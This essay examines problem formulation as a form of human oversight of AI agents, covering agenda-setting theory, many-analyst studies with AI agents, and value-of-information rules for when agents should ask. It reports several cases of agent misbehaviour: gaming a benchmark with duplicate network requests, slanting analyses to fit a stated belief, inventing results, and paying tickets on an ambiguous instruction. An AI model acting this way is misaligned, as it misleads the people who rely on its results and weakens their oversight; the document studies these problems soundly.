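# Who chooses the question: problem formulation as human oversight of AI agents

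## What does it mean for people to keep the choice of question?

Problem formulation means deciding which question to work on, what will count as an answer, and the scope and limits of the work. It has become a topic in AI oversight because people now delegate long stretches of work to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as code, search or email. An agent can do the reading, the analysis and much of the acting, but the person who delegates can still decide what the work is for. Several recent authors treat that decision as the part people should keep. How much control it gives them depends partly on what the decision includes, which is usually more than the opening instruction.

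Suppose a hospital manager sends an agent a one-line request to find out why patients miss appointments and fix the problem. The agent can read the booking system, run statistics on its data and send messages to patients. This ordinary request leaves choices open at five layers.

| Layer of choice | What the request leaves open | Part of problem formulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem | The missed appointments themselves, the clinic hours they waste, or the patients who go untreated | Yes |
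| What counts as success | Fewer missed appointments, a fuller schedule, shorter waits, or better health among the patients who stay away | Yes |
| Scope and limits | Which clinics and which months; how much to spend; whether the agent may message patients, charge fees or change bookings | Yes |
| Method choices that change the quantity estimated | Whether a cancellation an hour beforehand is a miss; whether to predict who will stay away or to measure what would bring them in | Yes, where the options answer different questions |
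| Details of execution | The programming language, the order of the database queries, the layout of the charts | No |

The three problems in the top row appear in the same booking data but need different remedies. Overbooking, which means giving two patients the same slot because one of them is expected to miss it, fills the wasted hours but does nothing for the patient who misses the appointment. Limits matter for a similar reason. An agent whose only aim is to reduce missed appointments could do so overnight by removing every patient who has missed two from the patient list.

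The choice of a success measure has affected how long patients wait at a real clinic. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studies scheduling systems that estimate each patient's chance of missing an appointment and put the likeliest absentees into overbooked slots or right after them. These systems minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the provider's overtime and the provider's idle time. At the large specialty clinic that prompted the research, Black patients had a higher probability of missing appointments, so the method gave them a disproportionate share of the bad slots, and in the clinic's data they waited about 30% longer than other patients. The researchers then changed the objective, replacing everyone's waiting time with that of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. The gap disappeared and the weighted sum stayed about the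 same. Objectives that ignored race did not achieve both results. The 30% figure comes from one clinic and may not carry over to others, but the remedy there was a different definition of a good schedule, and a manager who says only "fix it" leaves that definition to the agent. Whether equal waits should count at all is a judgment call between defensible options, which the evidence does not settle.

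Choices of method are the hard case because they look technical. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project served a company, called CarCorp in the paper, that refers would-be car buyers with poor credit to dealers who might finance them. The business team wanted better "lead quality". The analysts defined a good lead as one that a dealer could finance, and looked to the dealer's past decisions for evidence of that. They had little data on those decisions, so they used a credit score above 500 instead. Nobody had announced a new goal, but the task had changed. The analysts had set out to match each person with the dealer likeliest to lend, and ended up sorting people into two classes, the lower of which might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas point out that it is not obvious which version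 was fairer, because matching improves an applicant's chances of a loan, while sorting by score might push dealers beyond the sort of customer they had favoured before.

A workable test is whether two competent analysts who chose differently would be answering different questions. If they would reach the same answer by different routes, the choice is a detail of execution. In the hospital, a very accurate forecast of who will stay away can still give no idea of what would bring those people in, so these are different questions. The line is not sharp. Dropping incomplete records looks like a detail of execution, but if those records belong to patients without a telephone, dropping them changes which patients the question is about.

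### Ambiguity and missing information

A request can leave a choice open because its words have several meanings or because it omits something. "Write to the patients who missed appointments in March" is ambiguous because March could be when the patients missed their appointments or when the letters should be sent. "Fix it" has a clear meaning but doesn't indicate whether charging absentees a fee would be acceptable. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls this second condition underspecification, which it defines as a query and the available context together failing to determine the actions the user intended. The same words can therefore be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. If the agent can read a board decision that rules out fees, it can exclude that option without asking. An ambiguous sentence may also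 do no harm if the context leaves only one sensible reading.

In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it, notifying the user or asking for confirmation. The agent assumes that it should pay overdue tickets, and pays them. The researchers count this as misaligned behaviour because payment was only one possible reading and nothing in the context singled it out. It would be better for the agent to ask a clarifying question to find out which result the user wants.

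It is more useful to define an underspecified request as one that fits more than one intended result, even given everything else the agent can see. A definition based strictly on actions would cover almost every request, because an agent can usually reach the same result by several sequences of steps. The manager may not have an intended result yet, having never considered fees or unequal waits. In that case, the agent's question can only prompt the manager to form a preference.

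### Before, during and after the work

People can oversee an agent by setting the question before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and reviewing what it produced once it has finished. Each of these is a control point, a stage at which a person's decision can change what happens next. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) used all three when they had agents search for a new consensus protocol, the set of rules by which copies of a database on distant machines agree on the order of commands. The search took around 24 hours and cost about $199 in model use. It produced a protocol with lower average delays than the best existing ones on workloads that included writing data.

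Before the search, the researchers chose which failures the protocol had to survive, what correctness meant, which kinds of performance mattered and under what conditions to measure them. Those choices determined what the agent's feedback measured. Inspecting a run in progress let the researchers steer it early and avoid restarting. When they reviewed the results afterwards, they found a trick that neither the initial choices nor the inspection had prevented, in which the agent sent duplicate requests over two connections to the same destination. This reduced delays because the benchmark's model of delay drew random network jitter separately for each connection. The researchers removed the trick before the final evaluation.

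Their aim had been sound, but the way they measured it was flawed. Review is good for finding that kind of fault but poor for correcting a wrong aim, because by then the agent has spent the budget and, in the hospital example, sent the messages. Setting the question early takes few resources, but people know the least at that point. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a research agenda published online, adds that people who only review have no chance to guide the work, and that they become a bottleneck once agents produce output faster than anyone can read it. On this argument, the delay creates a reason to remove them from the process. The agenda is based on the experience of its author and a few other researchers with small numbers of agents, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

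Problem formulation continues after the work begins, though. In the project Passi and Barocas observed, the formulation changed whenever the data disappointed, although they note that practical guides to data mining mostly treat it as a first phase, an opening conversation between managers and analysts. The hospital's agent might find, halfway through, that many of the absent patients never received their letters because the hospital had old addresses. The question has then changed from why patients miss appointments to why the hospital cannot reach them, and someone has to decide whether that is now the agent's task. A manager who chose the original question carefully but heard nothing more would have kept only part of the choice.

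### Older accounts of choosing the problem

Management theorists named this failure long before there were AI agents. Statisticians distinguish two errors, seeing an effect that is absent and missing one that is present. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) added a third, the chance of having solved the wrong problem. *Dialectical Decision Theory*, an article in *Management Science*, proposed a decision-making method meant to reduce this error. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* helps to explain why the error is so easy to make. Consultants from different specialisms define the same situation as different problems, so one sees a fault in the organisation's structure where an industrial engineer sees a badly arranged flow of materials. Similarly, an agent that has access to the booking database but cannot talk to patients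 would probably find a scheduling problem.

An error of the third kind is possible only if a right problem exists. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think at work, doubted that they usually start with one. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983), he distinguished problem solving, which selects the best means to established ends, from problem setting, which defines the decision, the ends and the available means. People set a problem by naming the things they will attend to and framing the context in which they attend to them. In his example, engineering technique may be able to answer how best to build a road, but which road to build is a mix of geographical, financial and political questions that no technique settles. If the finished road destroys a neighbourhood, the planners face uncertainty again. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had gone further in 1973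 with their account of "wicked problems" in public planning. Such problems have no definitive formulation and no natural stopping point, and one cannot state them fully without already having some solution in mind. If missed appointments are a problem of this sort, the manager cannot hand over a complete question at the start, however carefully they try.

The standard scheme for dividing work between people and machines starts after the question has been chosen. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The model covers four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. But someone has already decided which information is worth acquiring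 before the first function starts. The manager could approve every message the agent sends, keeping the last function close to manual, without ever having chosen whether the problem was empty slots or untreated patients.

### The position and what it requires

Recent authors in quite different fields leave the choice of question to people. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026) writes about physics students who direct agents, and warns that a student who gives a vague specification silently cedes to the tool whatever it leaves open. Posing the problem comes first on Engelhardt's list of what must remain human, and its place there does "not weaken as models improve", because deciding what is worth computing is part of doing science. Burgelin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experience. The first responsibility they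 leave to researchers is to define meaningful problems and turn practical requirements into explicit objectives.

Engelhardt's claim concerns responsibility, so advances in agents' abilities could not refute it, and it cannot establish that the person who poses the problem controls the result. The claim of Burgelin and colleagues is about what agents and experts can do at present, so it could stop being true. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five studies for which a person set only a broad area and the agent formulated the specific question, so leaving formulation to people is now a choice rather than a technical necessity. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) accordingly grades research by where the decisive formulation came from, on a scale from human-formulated to AI-originated.

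In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as of tasks. They expect that a person will typically have to specify the values when success is a matter of preference. They also want agents to be able to recognise a request that is safe but ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge it or ask for human verification. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgements about how much work an AI should do and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. People seem to want the work and the authority kept separate, which is some reason to try to do so but isn't evidence that the attempt succeeds.

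The idea that people can oversee agents by keeping problem formulation for themselves therefore draws on several literatures and is not an established doctrine. It works only if five conditions hold.

1. The question shapes the result. If every sensible formulation led to the same text-message reminders, the manager's choice among them would be worth very little.
2. The agent recognises an open choice. An agent that takes "fix it" to mean "fill the empty slots", and registers no other reading, has nothing to raise.
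3. The agent returns the choice to a person. It could also recognise the choice and settle it alone, by a guess or a default.
4. The person decides it. The alternative is deferral, in which the person adopts the agent's option instead of making an independent judgment.
5. The work then answers the question set. An agent with instructions to help the patients who wait longest may still end up improving the average.

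Failures compound across the steps from recognising an open choice to finishing the work. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the open choices and returns 90% of those to the manager, the manager makes a real decision on 90% of the choices returned, and the finished work follows 90% of those decisions. The manager's judgment then determines about 66% of the open choices.

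## How much of the result does the choice of question settle?

Letting people choose the question gives them control only if different questions lead to different results. Political theory gives some reason to expect this, because whoever writes a proposal can often get most of what they want from someone who can only approve or refuse it. But in studies where many analysts work on the same question, they can still reach opposite answers, so the choice of question doesn't always settle the result.

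### Power over what comes to a decision

Around 1960, American sociologists who studied who ran a town usually found a small elite, while political scientists usually found that many groups shared power. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that the political scientists, who looked at disputed decisions and noted who prevailed, overlooked anyone powerful enough to keep a dispute from arising. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence, perhaps for fear of looking disloyal. The policy's defenders have won, but a researcher who counts votes sees no exercise of power because there was no vote.

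An agent can have this effect without anyone intending it. If its report on missed appointments offers the hospital manager three overbooking schemes, the manager can choose freely among them but doesn't think of phoning the patients who never come.

Decisions that nobody made are hard to study. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz's approach does not help empirical research and encourages a concern with the minutiae of politics. The problem is a little easier with agents, because their logs show options they considered and dropped, though not options that never occurred to them.

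### A proposer and an approver

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much an official gains from the power to propose. In their model, the official proposes a level of public spending, and voters can only accept or refuse it. If they refuse, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law. The official wants as much spending as possible and knows what the voters would accept.

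Suppose the hospital's clinic overbooks 20 appointments a week and the manager would like it to overbook 50. The agent is measured on filled hours, so it favours the largest number it can get. If the manager minds an excess and a shortfall equally, they will judge a proposal by its distance from 50. The present figure is 30 away, so they will accept anything up to 80. The agent proposes 80 and the manager accepts it, although they would have chosen 50 if they could have set the proposal.

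In general, if the approver's ideal is *m* and the fallback *q* is below it, the highest proposal that passes is 2*m* − *q*.

| Fallback if the manager refuses | Proposals the manager accepts | Result with this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |

At 80 the manager is no better off than if they had refused, so the proposer gets the whole benefit of the agreement. The exact figure depends on the manager minding both kinds of error equally, which Romer and Rosenthal do not assume. A manager who dislikes crowded waiting rooms more than empty ones would stop short of 80. Their general result requires only that the manager has a single most-preferred level and likes proposals less the further they are from it in either direction. The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse for the manager.

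School districts in Oregon could raise a certain sum without a vote, based on what they had spent in 1916, and in many districts that sum was zero. If voters there turned down a budget, they faced having no school money, so Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, those districts would spend more. A manager with a board meeting in the morning and nothing else to show is much like a district with a fallback of zero. The model also implies, rather oddly, that most voters can be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them. Similarly, standing permission to overbook 40 appointments would put the manager in a stronger position when the agent asked for more, because the manager would lose less by refusing.

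Several of the model's assumptions often fail for agents. The most important is that the approver cannot amend the proposal. Most people who work with an agent can reply "make it 50" and get 50. But the manager has to realise that another number was possible, and the agent may have to redo the work, which matters more after a 24-hour search than after a two-minute draft. The model also assumes that the two sides want different things. An agent that knew what the manager wanted and aimed for it would propose 50 itself, but an agent given a crude measure of success can still aim for something else. Finally, Romer and Rosenthal consider only a single vote, whereas a manager can refuse and ask for another proposal.

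Other assumptions in the model are too favourable to the approver. Romer and Rosenthal's voters know what they are voting on, but the manager may know the proposal only from the agent's description. The law fixes the voters' fallback, but an agent could change the manager's by filling the extra slots before it asks. Work with agents also often involves a series of approvals, and their order can matter. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* reviews theory on votes taken in sequence, in which the agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely and much less if they vote strategically. It then shows that the setter has more influence over strategic voters when free to use every kind of agenda that parliamentary practice allows. The model therefore fits an approval prompt with two buttons far better than an open conversation, because a manager who can only press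 a button leaves much of the real authority to whoever writes the proposal, despite having the formal authority.

### Changing the target and little else

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on the quantity that a system predicts. It examines commercial software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care, with the aim of finding those with the greatest health needs. The software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost is related to need, since sick people need expensive treatment, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

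The researchers estimated that removing this gap would raise Black patients' share of those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions of the predictor on the same data, changing only the target. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The problem with the original software was the decision to predict costs, and a check of its accuracy would not have revealed this because it predicted costs well.

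That is stronger evidence than a comparison of two hospitals would be, because the data and the method stayed the same. It is still one case, and in other settings changing the target might barely change who is selected.

A project's target can also change without dispute, much as in Bachrach and Baratz's account. In the car-finance project that Passi and Barocas observed, the business team could have objected to sorting applicants by credit score. But the change came out of a search for usable data, so nobody presented it to them as a decision about the company's goal.

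### Many analysts, one question

Competent people with the same question and the same data can reach different answers, so the choice of question doesn't settle everything. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*.

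Larger studies have found much the same. When 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same finance hypotheses on the same data. A standard error measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of the data. Menkveld and colleagues called the additional uncertainty from differences between researchers "nonstandard error", and found that it was sizable and that participants underestimated it.

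These results may mean that the question settles little and the answer depends on technique. Or the teams may have turned the same sentence into different questions without saying so. One team might compare the odds of a red card and another the difference in risk, and the sentence covers both quantities. These explanations are hard to tell apart with human teams, because each team does the analysis once and keeps few notes on the alternatives. AI agents are cheap enough to run hundreds of times, and their code is available afterwards.

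### The same experiment with AI agents

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same six questions about how a market had changed between 2015 and 2024. The agents analyzed about 7 billion records of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Of the agents, 100 ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on its Opus 4.6 model. Each worked in its own sealed environment, because agents in trial runs without one had read each other's reports. The agents chose their own measures, wrote the code and reported a yearly rate of change.

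The table gives the spread of their estimates as an interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of them. The last column shows the remaining spread among agents that made the same main choice.

| What the question asked about | Main choice that split the agents | Spread among all agents (percentage points a year) | Spread after the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices | Whether to take logarithms | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 |
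| Volatility within the day | Whether to take logarithms | 0.54 | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Market efficiency | Which measure of predictability to use | 2.43 | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Realised spread, roughly the gross profit of those who offer to trade | How to weight trades of different sizes | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Price impact of trades | Which measure of impact to use | 10.34 | 1.35 to 2.59, leaving out six agents with a rarer measure |
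| Daily trading volume | Whether to count dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

Trading volume is the clearest case. The agents were asked only whether daily volume had changed. Ninety agents counted dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both findings were right because SPY's price roughly doubled over the decade, so the dollar value traded could rise while the number of shares fell. Within each group the agents agreed almost perfectly, so nearly all the disagreement came from how they defined "volume".

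The quoted spread shows the opposite. The instructions defined it exactly, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen. The instructions also explained the realised spread, but the agents still differed widely because they weren't told how to weight large trades against small ones. On market efficiency, even agents that used the same measure disagreed. Among those that used autocorrelation, which measures how far one price movement predicts the next, some kept the plus or minus sign and others took the absolute size. The median estimate was a fall of 0.6% a year for the first group and a rise of 1.6% for the second. Taking the absolute size is a small change in the code, but it changes the question from which way prices are predictable to how predictable they are.

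The choice of model also affected how agents interpreted the request. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose the variance ratio. Half the Sonnet agents measured volume in dollars, compared with 80% of the Opus agents. In a follow-up reported in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. A manager who switches supplier could therefore get a different question answered even if the request stays the same.

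Letting the agents review one another did not resolve these choices. After written criticism from two AI reviewers, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread barely changed. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five best-rated reports, which did not agree on how to count volume. Of the 90 agents that had counted dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. The agents could not work out which kind of volume the person cared about, because nobody had told them. In the human finance study, however, rounds of peer review did narrow the differences.

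The agents were also more alike than the human finance teams. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams had worked with relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this uniformity. Uniformity isn't always bad, though. On the original finance task, Menkveld (2026) found that the human estimates had a tail reaching below −100,000% and the AI estimates did not.

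### What remains open once the quantity is fixed

Gao and Xiao's agents had to decide what to measure, whereas Bertran and colleagues told theirs exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the red-card records. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The results of the remaining runs still differed, and on a question about television news and political views they differed even in the direction of the effect. The agents had chosen different control variables, ways to pool survey years and regression methods. When the researchers instead gave the agents one human team's full written specification for the red-card question, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

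Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 published estimates about immigration and social policy, with increasingly detailed instructions. When given the original paper's methods, the agents matched its findings on direction and significance 69% and 78% of the time. When also given the statistical model, they matched more than 91% of the time. They reproduced the exact figures reliably only when they had the original code, partly because the paper had left out choices such as how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the income data.

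The wording of a request can also shift the result, even when the question is fixed. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short paragraph expressing a belief for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups reached opposing conclusions, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers who held such views. Similar gaps appeared when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity the agents would estimate. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, so reading the finished work would seldom have exposed the slant.

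Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an anti-immigration view on closely related data and found no shift in the overall estimates or verdicts. A difference in design may explain this. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 models and report one, which leaves a lot of room for selection, while Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model an agent delivered. The effect of an outright request for support is less in doubt. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for findings that backed the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. The agents had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. That rule is part of what counts as an answer, and a person can write it down before the work starts.

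### Which choices carry the most weight

The choice of what to measure seems to matter most. It determined whether agents found that trading volume had risen or fallen, and it nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Such choices can have equally large effects whether they look like statements of purpose or matters of technique. In Gao and Xiao's data, details of execution mattered much less once the agents agreed on a measure of volume. That result may understate the importance of the details, because 7 billion records leave little room for chance, and the details have more influence in small or patchy survey data. These experiments provide little evidence about limits on action, since no agent in them could charge a patient or cancel a booking.

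Choices about how to calculate uncertainty are harder to classify. In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao had agents retest ten published papers under 1,755 defensible specifications. For most of the papers, most specifications kept the direction of the published effect, but far fewer kept its statistical significance. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. In others, the conclusion depended on whether the analyst treated people in the same group as independent evidence. Two analysts who disagree about this are answering the same question, but one may report a finding and the other may not. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for research in general.

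A one-sentence question leaves so much open because the choices multiply. The agents that listed the options for those ten papers found between 10 and 28 decisions in each, and even ten decisions with two options each allow 1,024 different analyses. Nobody could settle every decision in advance, and most wouldn't affect the result enough to be worth a manager's time. A manager needs to find the few that change the answer, but people often can't name those beforehand. Kowal points out in *Stop Asking AI for Answers* that anyone who knew enough to specify every detail probably didn't need the agent. He suggests running the same analysis several times, looking for where the answers differ, and letting a person decide those points.

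Running an agent several times and comparing the reports is cheap. For the question about trading volume, this would have worked well with Sonnet, whose agents split evenly between measuring volume in dollars and in shares. It would probably have failed with Codex, because all five reports from five runs would most likely have said that volume fell, and the reader would have had no reason to suspect that the question had another meaning.

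## When is asking a person worth the interruption?

Running an agent several times can reveal that a request has more than one reading, but someone still has to judge whether the difference justifies an interruption. Decision theorists make this judgement with the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns something before acting. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models and traces it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and to Ronald Howard's "Information value theory" of 1966.

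### The rule

The agent needs a list of the results the person might intend, the probability *p*(*i*) of each intention *i*, the value *u*(*a*, *i*) of each possible action *a* under that intention, and the value *c* lost by asking.

If the agent acts at once, it should take the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the action's values weighted by the probabilities:

*V*(now) = max over *a* of Σ *p*(*i*) × *u*(*a*, *i*)

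If it asks and hears the answer *y*, it revises its probabilities and chooses again. It doesn't know the answer beforehand, so it averages over the answers it might get:

*V*(ask) = Σ *p*(*y*) × [max over *a* of Σ *p*(*i* given *y*) × *u*(*a*, *i*)]

It should ask when *V*(ask) − *V*(now) is greater than *c*.

Before counting the interruption, the expected benefit of an answer is never negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. The benefit is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a question. An agent split evenly between two interpretations of a request has no reason to ask if the same action is best under both.

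*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar rule in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but a user who does want the calendar would rather it opened without a question. Comparing the expected value of each option at each probability gives two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower one, ask between the two, and open the calendar above the upper one.

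The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it opens one. A fixed confidence threshold cannot adjust for this. In a guessing game that Dong and colleagues ran, the best-performing threshold was 90% when the penalty for asking a question was 0.01 and 50% when it was 0.10.

### A worked example

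A data manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer table", meaning the old records in it. The agent is 90% sure the manager wants them archived and sees a 10% chance that the manager wants them deleted. Acting on the right reading is worth 10 and acting on the wrong one is worth −5, so archiving at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. With a perfect answer from the manager, the agent would always get 10. The answer is therefore worth 1.5, and the agent should ask only if the harm from interrupting the manager is less than that.

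Now suppose a wrong guess is worth −200. Archiving has an expected value of 9 − 20 = −11, and deleting is far worse. The best move without asking is to leave the table alone, which is worth 0, and a perfect answer is worth 10.

| Value of a wrong guess | Best move without asking | Expected value of that move | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Archive | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| −40 | Archive | 5 | 5 |
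| −90 | Archive or do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| −200 | Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

The agent is equally confident in every row, but the answer is worth more than six times as much in the bottom row as in the top. The answer's value stops rising at −90 because a sensible agent facing a worse possible disaster would do nothing, so the answer can add only the value of finishing the job. This assumes that leaving the table alone does no harm. If the law required the company to delete old records by Friday, doing nothing would also do harm, and the answer would be worth more than 10.

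### Answers that may be wrong

People sometimes answer in a hurry or misremember what the table contains. Suppose the manager's answer is right 95% of the time, whichever reading is correct. If a wrong guess is worth −5, an agent that follows the answer can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. That is 0.75 more than it would get by archiving at once, so a 5% error rate halves the value of asking.

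If the answer is right 90% of the time, following it yields an expected 8.5, the same as not asking. A less reliable answer is worth nothing because it should not change the action. For example, when answers are right 80% of the time, a reply of "delete" raises the probability of that reading from 10% to only about 31%, so archiving still has the higher expected value. An agent that asked and followed the answer regardless would expect 7, compared with 8.5 if it had not asked.

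The same unreliable answer can still be useful when mistakes do a lot of harm. If a wrong guess is valued at −200, an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 3.2. A reply of "archive" makes archiving safe enough to try, and after a reply of "delete" the agent can still do nothing. It should delete on a single reply only if such replies are right more than about 99.4% of the time. Two independent "delete" replies, each 95% reliable, would be enough, which partly justifies confirmation prompts. But a manager who has misunderstood the question will probably confirm the mistake, so the second reply is often not independent.

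### One person and twenty agents

The burden of asking is harder to measure than it looks in the formula. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust the agent loses by asking too much, but leaves quantifying these to future work. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although people mind some questions more than others. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, 75% of the time they found the conversation whose questions scored worse for readability and usefulness more tiring. Usefulness accounted for almost all of this effect, so an unnecessary question is more tiring than a necessary one of the same length.

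Whether a question is worth the interruption also depends on how many other agents are asking. If 20 agents each ask three questions an hour, and each question takes two minutes to answer, the manager needs 120 minutes an hour. Even a manager who did nothing else would fall another hour behind every hour. A manager who can spare 20 minutes an hour can answer ten of the 60 questions. Tomašev and colleagues connect this limit to "span of control", a management term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. At this rate, the manager's 20 minutes would cover three agents. For the manager to answer all 20 agents, each could ask only one question every two hours.

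When attention is this scarce, an agent should ask a question only if it is worth more than the best question it would displace. If ten of the other questions are worth at least 4 each, the agent with the customer table should not ask one worth 1.5. It should ask if it is the manager's only agent and the interruption is minor.

A crude way to raise the threshold is to limit each agent to a fixed number of questions. In tests with simulated customers, Zhang and colleagues found that limits of one to three questions per task cut the demand on attention by 36% to 73%. The limited agents kept 86% to 94% of their task scores, but only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, reduced the demand on attention by just 16%.

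In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) instead charge each agent for the delay its question causes the others. In their model, an agent can search the records for a missing detail, do work that doesn't depend on it, or submit a question to a person who is available only some of the time. If two agents both need an answer to continue, the one that goes first is charged for the other's extra wait. Suppose the person is available half the time, and delay costs 4 per period on one task and 1 on the other. If the more urgent question goes first, the other task waits two extra periods on average, so the first agent is charged 2.

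In simulations, this policy cost 2.3% less with four tasks, and 12.1% less with 48, than one in which each agent ignored the others. A search that doesn't seem worthwhile for one agent may be worthwhile overall if it frees the person to help the rest, so the agents that ignored one another asked too often and searched too little.

This interaction also makes it hard to rank questions. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone always puts the right question first. In their example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B instead, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for the third task.

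Even choosing a unit to measure the value of an answer is difficult. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in expected utility that information brings from the most a decision maker should pay for it. Its results count against using the increase in expected utility to compare the value of information across decision problems when attitudes to risk matter.

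Batching questions spares the person from switching back and forth, and one answer about old records might settle the same point for several agents. Timing also matters to the person. Horvitz found that users preferred LookOut to wait longer before offering help when they were reading a longer email. But an agent that holds its question until the person's next break may spend that time working towards the wrong result.

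An agent can submit its question at once, carry on with other work, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner than one with nothing left to do, because the reply can arrive while it works, whereas searching for the answer would take time from that work. A well-designed agent may therefore ask more questions than a poor one, so the number of questions is a weak measure of how well an agent uses people's time. Their model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess, so it cannot show when guessing would be better.

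### Between asking and guessing

An agent that decides not to interrupt still has several alternatives to a silent guess.

| Option | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the environment | The answer is probably in files or records the agent can read | The records may be silent or out of date |
| Take a reversible default and state the assumption | Mistakes are cheap to undo | Somebody has to read the note and notice the mistake |
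| Prepare several versions | The product is a draft or a calculation | The person has to compare them, and many actions allow only one version |
| Ask later | The missing detail affects only the later steps | Work already done may be wasted |

Inspection usually comes first because it takes none of the manager's time. For example, the company may have a written policy on old customer records. But each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, so the agent should stop at some point. In one of Wang and colleagues' numerical examples, the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to about 2% on the sixth, and an agent already waiting for a reply should give up after five failures.

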